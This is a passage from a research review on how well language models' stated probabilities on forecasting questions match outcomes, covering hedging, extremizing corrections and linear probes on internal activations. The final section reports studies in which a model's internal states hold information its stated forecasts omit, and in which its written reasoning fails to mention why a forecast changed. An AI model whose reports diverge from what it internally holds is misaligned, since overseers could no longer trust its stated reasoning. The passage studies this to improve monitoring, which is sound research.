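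In their report on the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues write that models often give about 60% to events with a true probability of 85%. As examples, they print excerpts from two reasoning traces by OpenAI's o3. In the first, o3 estimates the probability that an index of US corporate bonds will rise over the next month. The trace cites a base rate of about 61% of months, starts from 62%, mentions the Federal Reserve and thin summer trading, and settles on 60%. The index rose, but the example is weak evidence of hedging because the trace includes reasons for the change, and the estimate moved only two points and ended close to the base rate.

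The model hedged more explicitly in the second trace. The question, asked in July 2024, was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated from the record's 14-year survival that it had a chance above 99% of lasting any given week. It then considered the races about to begin in Paris and the risk of a wrong update to Wikipedia, and cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against such unknowns. The risks were real, so 97% may have been reasonable. It would take the outcomes of about 6,000 independent questions to show reliably that 98% was better than 97%.

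Neither trace shows a cut nearly as large as the one from 85% to 60%. The system's record over many questions is better evidence. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the system's ForecastBench forecasts by different factors, and a factor of 2.27 gave the best Brier score. That factor is an estimate of the calibration slope, with *a* fixed at zero. It implies that the system should have given about 72% to events it put at 60%, and about 96% to events it put at 80%.

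The best factor for the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, so these forecasts were also too close to 50%. Language model training cannot explain the superforecasters' hedging. One possible explanation is that both sets of forecasts combine several opinions, which can leave the combined forecast too close to 50% even when none of the individual forecasts are.

Yang and colleagues found similar hedging on Prophet Arena, where the models are given recent news and the market price. When the market was almost certain of an event, the models usually gave it a lower probability. Llama 4 Scout was especially unlikely to give probabilities near 100%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market price more closely. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were sometimes above the market price when that price was 50% to 60%, but below it when the price was highest.

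The comparison is hard to interpret because it covers only markets that resolved "yes". Suppose a model assigns a 92% probability to each of 100 events that the market puts at 97%, and 92 of them happen. The model's probabilities match the outcome rate exactly, but a plot of only those 92 events would make it look underconfident. A model biased toward "no" would also look underconfident on such a plot.

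Across all markets, the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had average calibration errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, slightly below the market's 6.9. This is evidence against severe hedging, but it doesn't show much about high probabilities. The average event had 53 markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. When only one of an event's markets can resolve "yes", most forecasts should be close to zero.

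In Metaculus's first bot tournament, in the third quarter of 2024, the bots also stayed closer to 50% than the Pros did. But their main calibration error was forecasting too high across the scale, which is a negative *a* rather than a steep slope. Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that when the bot team forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time. That gap could also come from hedging, but on the five questions where the bots did worst against the Pros, they had forecast 70% to 75% and the answer was always "no". The bots were also worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their average forecast was 21 points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 36 points for the Pros.

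### Evidence that models are overconfident

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. The models had no search tool, and the prompt told them to be calibrated. When they were more than 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

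Some of the study's worst figures probably result from the answer format. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%. It apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so a "no" followed by 95 meant a 5% chance of the event, but Nel scored it as 95%. This would explain why events that GPT-5.2 supposedly put at 90% or more happened only 34% of the time, although its answers at that confidence level were right 72% of the time. It also undermines Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made calibration worse, which rested largely on GPT-5.2's results.

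DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same mismatch, with 204 "no" answers and 42 numbers below 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, with 191 "no" answers and 177 numbers below 50%, so its results are easier to trust. Events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, and events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time. A calibration line fitted to Nel's ten groups of its forecasts has a slope of about 0.5 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 0.65), so its probabilities on these questions were clearly too extreme.

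Researchers disagree about whether models typically err toward overconfidence or caution. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) describe models' stated forecasts as often overconfident. They cite Nel as well as Halawi and colleagues, although the finished system built by Halawi and colleagues erred mainly toward caution. Recalibration improved the scores of Metaculus's bots in the first half of 2025, but it could have corrected either error.

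Most of these measurements also predate the models that produced the near ties of 2026. In early 2025, one bot maker surveyed by Wilson and Bash of Metaculus already thought that newer models might need less correction and that adjusting their forecasts could soon do more harm than good.

### How both findings can be true

| Study | Information given to the model | Forecasts measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
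| Halawi and colleagues | News summaries | Average of six | Well calibrated; remaining error mostly too timid |
| Alur and colleagues | The system's own searches | Combination of several runs | Too timid (best factor 2.27) |
| Yang and colleagues | News and market prices | Single forecasts | Below high market prices on events that happened |
| Nel | Question and resolution criteria | Single forecasts | Too bold (slope about 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.5) |

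The studies that found underconfident forecasts gave the models news, and the one that found overconfident forecasts did not. A model that adjusts its confidence too little to the information it has would produce both results. Suppose a model forecasts 80% whenever it rates "yes" as more likely and 20% whenever it rates "no" as more likely. Given only the question, it might favor the correct answer 65% of the time, for a slope of about 0.45, which indicates overconfidence. If it also has the news and favors the correct answer 95% of the time, the slope is about 2.1, which indicates underconfidence.

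Averaging also changes the slope. For example, the evidence might support 70% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. A model's runs give 90% or 50% equally often on the first half, and 50% or 10% equally often on the second. Events that a single run puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time, so the runs are overconfident, with a slope of about 0.4. The average of many runs is 70% on the first half and 30% on the second, which is perfectly calibrated.

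If the runs find different evidence, their average can be too close to 50%. Suppose two runs start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces should say 84%, because the two odds of 7 to 3 multiply to 49 to 9, but the average is still 70%. Both runs are calibrated, but their average has a slope of 2. The AIA Forecaster's runs search independently, so this could account for some of its hedging.

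Dai and colleagues point out that a perfect system would answer a mathematics problem with 100% confidence, whereas many future events are uncertain for everyone. A model that is overconfident about quiz answers therefore may not be overconfident about elections. Hedging hurts a model's score more on nearly settled questions, which are common on ForecastBench.

### Proposed causes

Alur and colleagues think hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Halawi and colleagues similarly suspected safety training. Nel suggests that the same kind of feedback causes overconfidence, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. None of them tested the idea, and human feedback doesn't explain either hedging or overconfidence if it accounts for both equally well.

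Other research gives some support to Nel's version. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites a finding that models favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and rarely use words such as "possibly". It also cites a test in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, however good the explanations were. But a model could write decisive prose and still give cautious probabilities.

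To test whether post-training makes a model hedge, researchers could give it the same questions and articles before and after post-training and compare the calibration slopes. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes a related comparison on multiple-choice exam questions. The model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Post-training can therefore harm calibration, but stated probabilities about future events may behave differently.

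The same experiment would help test a second explanation, that models learned to hedge from their training data. People often write that anything can happen, and journalists seldom report probabilities as high as 98%. If models learned to hedge from such text, they should already do so before post-training.

Fear of large penalties may also cause hedging. It clearly influences people who build bots, since they choose the caps. A model could have learned from human forecasters that extreme probabilities are risky. Researchers could test this by describing a different scoring rule in the prompt and checking whether the model's most extreme forecasts change. Alur and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce hedging, which suggests that it does not depend much on a model's instructions.

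Rounding can explain very little of the hedging toward 50%. Rounding every forecast to the nearest 5% would typically worsen the Brier score by about 0.0002, and it would move as many forecasts away from 50% as toward it. Rounding matters mainly near 0% and 100%, where a model that never gives 99% must give either 95% or 100%.

There is better evidence that missing information causes middling probabilities. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with no articles, prices or background. On events after the models' training cutoffs, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the average frequency. Their errors were much more alike than on older events, and Li and colleagues concluded that the models shared a strategy of hedging near that frequency.

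Justified uncertainty would produce the same pattern. If four forecasters know almost nothing and all say 30%, they will all have small errors when the event does not happen and large errors when it does. Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Claude Opus into Murphy's components. Miscalibration contributed 0.012 to a score of 0.193, so correcting it completely would have improved the score only to about 0.181. This miscalibration still amounts to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between forecasts and frequencies, and the study does not report its direction. But the model mainly lacked information about individual questions, which more extreme probabilities would not have supplied.

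### What hedging would mean for credences

A model that assigns 60% to events that happen 80% of the time could, like Cara, either be giving its evidence too little weight or be 80% confident and cautiously reporting a lower number. The 60% may also just be the model's wording for "probably", with no settled degree of confidence behind it.

These accounts predict different behaviour. If a ticket costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, a model with a credence of 80% should buy it, whatever probability it states, while a model with a credence of 60% should refuse. If the caution is a habit of phrasing, it should depend on the format, and might disappear when the model gives odds or says in how many of 1,000 similar cases the event would happen.

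Existing experiments were not designed to separate these possibilities. A model that always gives 60% in place of 80% and 40% in place of 20% loses no information, so it would pass the test that Yamin and colleagues used. Moving every probability proportionally closer to 50% also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, and Smolin and Wilder mainly measured rankings.

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were often reluctant to bet, which is some evidence against the idea that those models held more extreme probabilities than they reported. If they had, they should have bet at lower stated probabilities, unless a reluctance to gamble stopped them. A better test would use events on which a model's forecasts are known to be too close to 50%, and compare its stated probability with the highest price it will pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. Researchers can also look for a more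 extreme probability in the model's internal activity.

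## Extremizing forecasts after the fact and what it implies

Some forecasting systems extremize their forecasts, meaning they move them further from 50% before submitting them. This takes one line of code and uses no new evidence. If it improves the score over many questions, the original forecasts were too close to 50%. The improvement does not show why, and the possible reasons imply different things about the model's credences.

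### The formula

The usual method multiplies the log-odds of the forecast *p* by a factor *d* to get a corrected forecast *p*′:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *d* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This is the same as raising the odds to the power *d*, so we can also write

*p*′ = *p*^*d* / (*p*^*d* + (1 − *p*)^*d*)

An extremizing factor of 1 leaves forecasts unchanged. Larger factors move them towards 0 or 100%, and factors below 1 move them towards 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% stays the same whatever the factor.

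Platt scaling is a more general correction. It passes the log-odds through a logistic curve with a slope *d* and a shift *c*:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*d* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*]))

Extremization is Platt scaling without a shift. If *c* is zero, the exponential equals ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*, and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*^*d* gives the extremization formula. Alur and colleagues derive this equivalence in their report on the AIA Forecaster, which uses a fixed *d* of √3, or about 1.73.

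A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 2.02, or 67%. The same exponent turns 85% into 95% and 97% into 99.8%. The table shows how these changes affect the Brier score.

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Brier gain if the event happens | Brier loss if it does not | Frequency needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.050 | 0.087 | 63% |
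| 85% | 95% | 0.020 | 0.185 | 90% |
| 97% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.054 | 98.4% |

The break-even frequency is halfway between the old forecast and the new one. If a forecaster's 85% forecasts come true 88% of the time, the forecaster is underconfident, but this correction would overshoot and make the score worse. A factor of √3 helps only when the calibration slope is above roughly 1.2 to 1.4. The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. A 97% forecast of an event that does not happen receives a penalty of 3.5 before the correction and 6.0 after it.

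The formula moves forecasts near 25% and 75% the most, by about 12 percentage points. Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements near these values, among forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Extremization cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. It also moves every forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the actual outcome.

### Why an average can need sharpening

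Suppose ten forecasters start from even odds, and each ends up at 60%. If they all read the same article, the right combined forecast is 60%. If each has a separate piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent once we know whether the event happens, the right combined forecast is about 98%, because their individual odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to about 58 to 1. The average is 60% in both cases.

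Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, and the sum of *n* log-odds is *n* times their average. If *n* forecasters start from even odds and have independent evidence, the correct factor by which to multiply their average log-odds is therefore *n*. The factor is 1 if they all have the same evidence, and for most groups it is somewhere in between.

A standard defence of extremization is that forecasters can give the same probability for different reasons. If they all say 60%, someone who knew all their reasons "would have a right to much higher confidence", according to a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues quoted in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). Baron and colleagues average the probabilities and then apply an extremizing formula. Satopää and colleagues, also in 2014, average the log-odds and multiply the result by a factor.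 Before any extremizing, forecasts of 60% and 90% have an average probability of 75%, while the average of their log-odds corresponds to 79%.

Both methods treat 50% as the starting point, which is often wrong. Suppose an event has a base rate of one in three, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise their forecast to 50%. Each has doubled the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1. Combining their evidence should double the odds twice, to 2:1, or 67%, but the extremization formula would leave the forecast at 50%.

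Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. In their example, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days. A forecast of 30% there reflects evidence for rain, but multiplying its log-odds by √3 lowers it to 19%. Platt scaling can avoid this mistake with a shift that leaves a forecast of 10%, rather than 50%, unchanged.

Shared evidence can even reverse the correction. In an example adapted from theirs, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Before seeing any loans, they consider every default rate equally likely, so the right forecast after seeing some loans is (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2). One analyst has seen two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the other has seen one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

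If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right combined forecast is 4/6, or 67%. But if both analysts saw one of the defaulted loans, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%. This is less extreme than the average because the average counts the shared default twice. Someone who sees only the 75% and the 50% cannot tell which case applies.

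*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses a similar problem in which forecasters see different parts of the evidence. The ideal amount of sharpening varies between questions, following a Cauchy distribution with a median of at least 1. Because this distribution has very heavy tails, a factor that suits the typical question can be far from ideal for a particular one.

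### What the √3 result covers

The factor √3 comes from a theorem about combining experts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider someone who knows the experts' forecasts and the prior, meaning the forecast that everyone would make without any special information. This person does not know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden look for a rule that does reasonably well however it overlaps, provided that extra evidence has diminishing returns. Their rule is

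combined forecast = prior + *d* × (average forecast − prior)

and for *k* experts they use the factor

*d* = *k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2) / (*k*² − *k* − 1)

This gives a factor of 1 (no correction) for one expert, 1.29 for two and 1.62 for ten, approaching √3 as the number of experts grows. With ten experts, the rule guarantees at least 23% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve, compared with 18% for the plain average. The factor is chosen to limit the damage in the worst case, so it may not be the best one for a typical group.

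The original rule also works on the probabilities themselves (or on any other quantity, such as economic growth), whereas the AIA Forecaster applies √3 to log-odds. The two versions agree near 50%. With a factor of √3, a prior of 50% and an average of 60%, both give about 67%. But with the same prior and an average of 85%, the original rule would give an impossible 111%. If the prior is one in three and the average is 40%, the original rule raises the forecast to 45%, while the log-odds version lowers it to 33%.

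Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem therefore does not justify the way the AIA Forecaster uses the number. Alur and colleagues have a separate, practical reason for the choice: a factor taken from elsewhere is less likely to be overfitted to the test questions. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works.

### Whether repeated runs have different evidence

Repeated runs of one model share their training and their reading of the question, and they often find the same articles. That suggests they are closer to ten people with one article than to ten people with ten. We can estimate how close from the formula that Lichtendahl and colleagues give for equally informed, calibrated forecasters. In its simplest form, the factor for moving the average of *k* forecasts away from the base rate is

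*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' information. For ten forecasters, the factor is 10 when the correlation is zero, 1.8 when it is 0.5 and 1.1 when it is 0.9. A factor of √3 would be right if the correlation were about 0.53.

The gain from averaging implies that the AIA Forecaster's runs on the same question have a standard deviation of roughly 6.5 percentage points. If its forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points between questions, the correlation between two runs is 1 − 6.5²/25², or about 0.93, and the extremizing factor for ten runs is 1.06. If the standard deviations are instead 7.7 points between runs and 20 points between questions, the factor is still only about 1.15. These factors would be somewhat larger in log-odds, but still far below 2.27, the factor that gave this system its best score.

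Averaging also pulls forecasts slightly toward 50%, which calls for some sharpening. If runs scatter evenly around 86% on the log-odds scale, their average probability is slightly below 86%, because equal steps in log-odds change the probability less above 86% than below it. With a spread of 6.5 points, this lowers the average by only about one point.

Most of the AIA Forecaster's underconfidence therefore probably existed in its single runs, before any averaging. The information-sharing argument is a more plausible explanation for the superforecasters, whose best factor was 1.72, because about eight people answered each question and they had read different things.

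### The correction on ForecastBench

Alur and colleagues tested several corrections in a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model and ten runs per question.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten runs) | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling with a fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the other questions in the benchmark | 0.1071 |
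| Platt scaling fitted to an older dataset from Halawi and colleagues | 0.1104 |

The fixed correction improved the score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 from averaging ten runs instead of using one. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.1110 on the same questions, better than the uncorrected average but worse than the corrected one, although the difference from the corrected average was not statistically significant. Extremization can improve people's forecasts too, so Alur and colleagues also corrected the superforecasters' numbers. The AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even with the factor that, in hindsight, gave the superforecasters their best score.

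Some of the 0.0064 may come from another part of the system. Alur and colleagues report the same 0.1076 for the complete AIA Forecaster, in which a supervising agent first investigates disagreements between the runs. In a separate test, that agent scored 0.1125 without statistical correction. If the 0.1076 includes the agent's work, the correction contributed about 0.005.

The fitted correction did only slightly better than √3 (about 1.73), so the score is not very sensitive to the exact factor. A system whose best factor is 2.27 will get most of the available improvement by using 1.73.

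The correction fitted to the older dataset is a better test of whether one rule works on different questions. It achieved about half the improvement of a correction fitted to the benchmark itself. More flexible methods transferred less well. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that preserves the order of the forecasts, scored 0.1097 when fitted to the benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted to the older data, barely better than no correction.

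### A later system that the same correction made worse

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues tried the same factor on a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search. The 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions again came from ForecastBench and were released between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Alur co-wrote both papers, so the team had no obvious reason to want the correction to fail, though they were presenting a different method as better.

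The result does not show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. If its forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the correction would have worsened the score by about 0.0075, three times the actual loss. With the same spread, a loss of 0.0025 corresponds to a calibration slope of about 1.2, so the model may have been slightly underconfident and √3 too strong a correction. But this estimate depends on the spread, and a calibrated model that gave many forecasts near 0 and 100% could also have lost only 0.0025.

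Among other differences between the two experiments, the AIA Forecaster correction was applied to a combination of ten runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues corrected one run per question. They describe the input as an average of several runs, but their formula and the starting score of 0.1517 are those of a single run. Their average of ten runs scored 0.1417, but they do not report its score after extremizing, which would show directly whether averaging creates the need for a correction.

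The underlying model is a more likely cause of the difference than averaging. GPT-5.1 came out about seven months after o3, and newer models may hedge less. Averaging probably does not explain most of the difference, since the AIA Forecaster's runs were too similar.

The prompt seems an unlikely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. That warning should produce more hedging, which would make extremization more useful. The search tools and questions also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

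### Whether one factor works everywhere

Other systems need a correction in the opposite direction. Dai and colleagues collected single forecasts from several models on Metaculus and Polymarket questions and found that the forecasts were overconfident. They fitted Platt scaling on questions that resolved between April and July 2025 and tested it on later ones. Their version of Platt scaling applies the curve to the probability itself rather than to its log-odds, so its slope cannot be compared with *d*.

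For Claude Sonnet 4, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. The correction preserves the order of the forecasts, so the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not stayed at 72%. Qwen3-32B improved from 0.158 to 0.142. The correction did not improve a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on forecasting outcomes, which went from 0.137 to 0.138.

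Dai and colleagues then applied the fitted corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Qwen3-32B's score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's stayed at 0.258. A correction that includes a shift also depends on how often the questions used to fit it resolved "yes". If that frequency differs on another platform, the shift will be wrong there even if the model expresses its confidence the same way. The failure to improve either score is therefore weaker evidence against a stable factor than against a stable combination of slope and shift.

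The right factor may also depend on how close a question is to being settled. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models to forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, without showing them the price. They measured skill as one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model did better than the market. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of +0.30 when the price was within ten percentage points of 50%, and −0.69 when the price was below 10% or above 90%.

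Hedging alone could produce such a large deficit. Suppose the market gives 3% to each of many events, and 3% of them happen. A model that gives 17% to all of them has a skill of −0.67. Extremizing by √3 would lower its forecasts to 6% and bring its skill close to zero. But a model that has missed the latest news will sometimes be confident of the wrong outcome, and extremizing makes those forecasts worse. On the markets with extreme prices, Claude's forecast sometimes differed from the price by more than 20 points, and the price was closer to the outcome in about 80% of those cases. Some of these differences look too large to be explained by hedging alone.

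Claude's skill also ranged from +0.29 on sports to −0.61 on financial markets. Lee and colleagues did not fit a correction to any of these groups, and groups can differ in skill without differing in calibration slope. Still, the variation in skill is a reason to fit the factor separately by topic and by time to resolution before assuming that one value works for all questions.

### Four readings of a successful correction

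When extremization improves a system's score, at least four explanations are possible. The model may hold a more extreme credence than it reports. Each run may report a suitable credence, but averaging the runs may make the combined number too cautious. The model may use percentages differently from people, so that its "60%" means what people mean by "70%". Or the model may have no credence at all, and its number may only be a signal that statisticians can turn into a good forecast. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

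| Explanation | Best factor for single runs | Across topics | Across models | The model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreported credence | Above 1 | Stable if the habit of caution is general | Varies with training | Follow the corrected number |
| Averaging | About 1 | Varies with how much the runs' evidence differs | Similar if the runs' evidence overlaps equally | Follow each run's own number |
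| Private scale | Above 1 | The same | Each model may have its own | Follow the corrected number |
| Signal without a credence | Any value | No reason to be stable | No reason to be stable | Need not follow either number |

Averaging is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers who have ten runs per question can compute the best extremizing factor for single runs, for averages of two or five, and for the average of all ten. If averaging is responsible, the factor should start near 1 and rise with the number of runs. It should stay near 1 if every run receives the same articles. GPT-5.1's single runs fit this explanation, since a factor of √3 was too strong for them, but that study did not test the averages. The AIA Forecaster fits it poorly because its runs agreed closely.

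The AIA Forecaster's results would make more sense if the model were more confident than its stated probabilities suggest. In that case, a different scoring rule or answer format should bring the stated probability closer to the extremized one. Simple prompt changes did not reduce hedging, which counts against this explanation, although a habit learned in training might also resist such changes.

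A private scale would explain that resistance, since a model that uses "60%" to mean 70% is already reporting its full confidence. If a model has such a scale, one conversion should work for it on every topic and in every run. Dai and colleagues' results on Kalshi are evidence against this for the models they tested, subject to the reservation about the shift. The correction fitted to older questions partly worked, which is weak evidence for a private scale, but the older dataset differed in more than its topics.

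If extremizing converts a model's private scale into its real credences, it should also leave related forecasts at least as consistent with each other as before. Often it makes them less consistent. Suppose a model gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 100%. Multiplying their log-odds by √3 changes these to 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to 77%. The new numbers can be the model's real credences in all three candidates only if those credences are incoherent.

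In the GPT-5.1 experiment, the original forecasts were not fully coherent. The correction increased the average squared error between the forecasts for an event and its opposite from 0.047 to 0.076, but reduced the error across larger sets of mutually exclusive outcomes by 5%. The increase is not strong evidence against a private scale, because Yuan and colleagues collected the two forecasts in separate runs, and stretching the forecasts also stretches the random differences between runs. But it doesn't suggest that the √3 correction improves GPT-5.1's percentages.

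A successful correction doesn't show that the model has credences. John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, which sort examples into two groups and give each example a score. The scores can be any positive or negative number, so they are not probabilities. Platt scaling turns them into useful probabilities, but few people would conclude that the classifier had been confident all along. A language model's "60%" looks more like a report of confidence than such a score does, but the statistics of correcting it would be the same.

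Evidence about the model's other behaviour is more useful. Smolin and Wilder found that the stated probabilities of strong models predict their other answers well, which makes it less likely that those probabilities are merely a signal. But they mainly measured rankings, so their results cannot show whether a model acts on 60% or on 67%. A stricter experiment would fit the extremizing factor to outcomes in one field, such as elections, and use it to predict the prices the model will pay for bets in another, such as sports. If the corrected probabilities predicted those prices better than the stated ones, it would be hard to argue that the correction only repairs a signal.

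## Stated probabilities compared with internal states

If a model's credence differs from the probability it states, the difference may be detectable inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers with access to the model can save these activations and look in them for a better forecast than the stated one.

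Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. In the simplest case, a probe multiplies each activation in the list *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

To find the weights *w*, researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers. They adjust the weights so that p tends to be high when the model was right and low when it was wrong. They then test the probe on new questions.

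### A probe on a forecasting model

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained to forecast. This was a backtest on OpenForesight, a dataset of resolved questions with short answers rather than yes or no. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing, and the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court.

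The prompt usually included five news articles and explained the Brier score. The model reasoned in writing, named an answer and stated the probability that this answer was correct. Another language model then judged whether the answer matched the outcome. The test ran each of 302 questions ten times.

The researchers measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the runs into bins by confidence and took the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more:

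ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in bin b, N is the total number of runs, acc_b is the share of correct answers in bin b, and conf_b is the average confidence in bin b.

The model's stated probabilities had an error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the best probe. Stated probabilities below 50% were close to the actual frequencies, but those above 50% were too high. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were correct 44% of the time.

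Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Discrimination, stated | Discrimination, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
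| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probes read the model's written reasoning as well as the prompt. This reasoning sometimes contains a draft of the answer or the probability, which a probe could pick up instead of a separate internal state. The researchers always cut the text off before the final answer, and for the GLM models they also repeated the comparison without the runs that contained drafts. For GLM-4.7-Flash, this left only 423 of 2,960 runs, and the probe's lead in discrimination fell to 0.055, with a 95% interval that includes zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 runs remained, and the probe had a clear lead of 0.110. Probes trained on shuffled outcomes did no better than chance.

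The result for Eternis-Forecaster probably makes the probe look slightly better than it is. The researchers trained 756 probes on the model (three types, at 36 layers and seven points in the text) and apparently chose the best one by its scores on the test questions. They chose the GLM probes using separate questions.

### Whether recalibration would do as well

Training teaches a probe how often the model is right in different circumstances. A statistician could learn much the same thing from the stated probabilities alone. For example, changing Eternis-Forecaster's 93% forecasts to 70% and its 75% forecasts to 44% would remove much of its calibration error.

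Sarfati and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with a probe of its internal states, using competition mathematics rather than forecasts. The model had been trained to report calibrated confidence. After recalibration, its stated confidence had an error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, but the probe was still better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Before Platt scaling, its probes matched or beat confidence measures based on the model's outputs. After both were scaled, the output measures generally had lower calibration errors, though one probe kept the best Brier score by a small margin, 0.184 against 0.187.

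Probes can also be badly calibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions. They were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, but their average calibration error was 0.341 before any correction.

The probe's better calibration is therefore weak evidence that Eternis-Forecaster's internal credences are more accurate than its stated probabilities. The GLM-4.5-Air result is stronger evidence of unreported information, because that model's probe was better at discrimination, which recalibration cannot improve.

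### Removing articles and skipping the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and compared the average stated probability over three runs with and without it. The average moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs with the same prompt.

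Some of these cases may be noise. If Eternis-Forecaster's runs have a spread of 6.5 points, as the AIA Forecaster's do, two averages of three runs would differ by more than five points about 35% of the time even if the missing article had no effect. The researchers also counted 35% of their comparisons as high-impact. Eternis-Forecaster's spread may be smaller, in which case more of the changes are real. But a change in the stated probability can also mean that the model switched to a different answer.

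When the researchers added a misleading article instead, the model's reasoning more often disclosed the article's influence. The model accepted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, it did so 78.5% of the time. In those cases, the model stated its new forecast without explaining the change. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector because of the 78.5% result, but that name is too strong because the model did not conceal its new forecast.

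In another experiment, the researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately by filling in an empty reasoning section. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same as with reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). On 67% of the questions, the immediate answer was the one it gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

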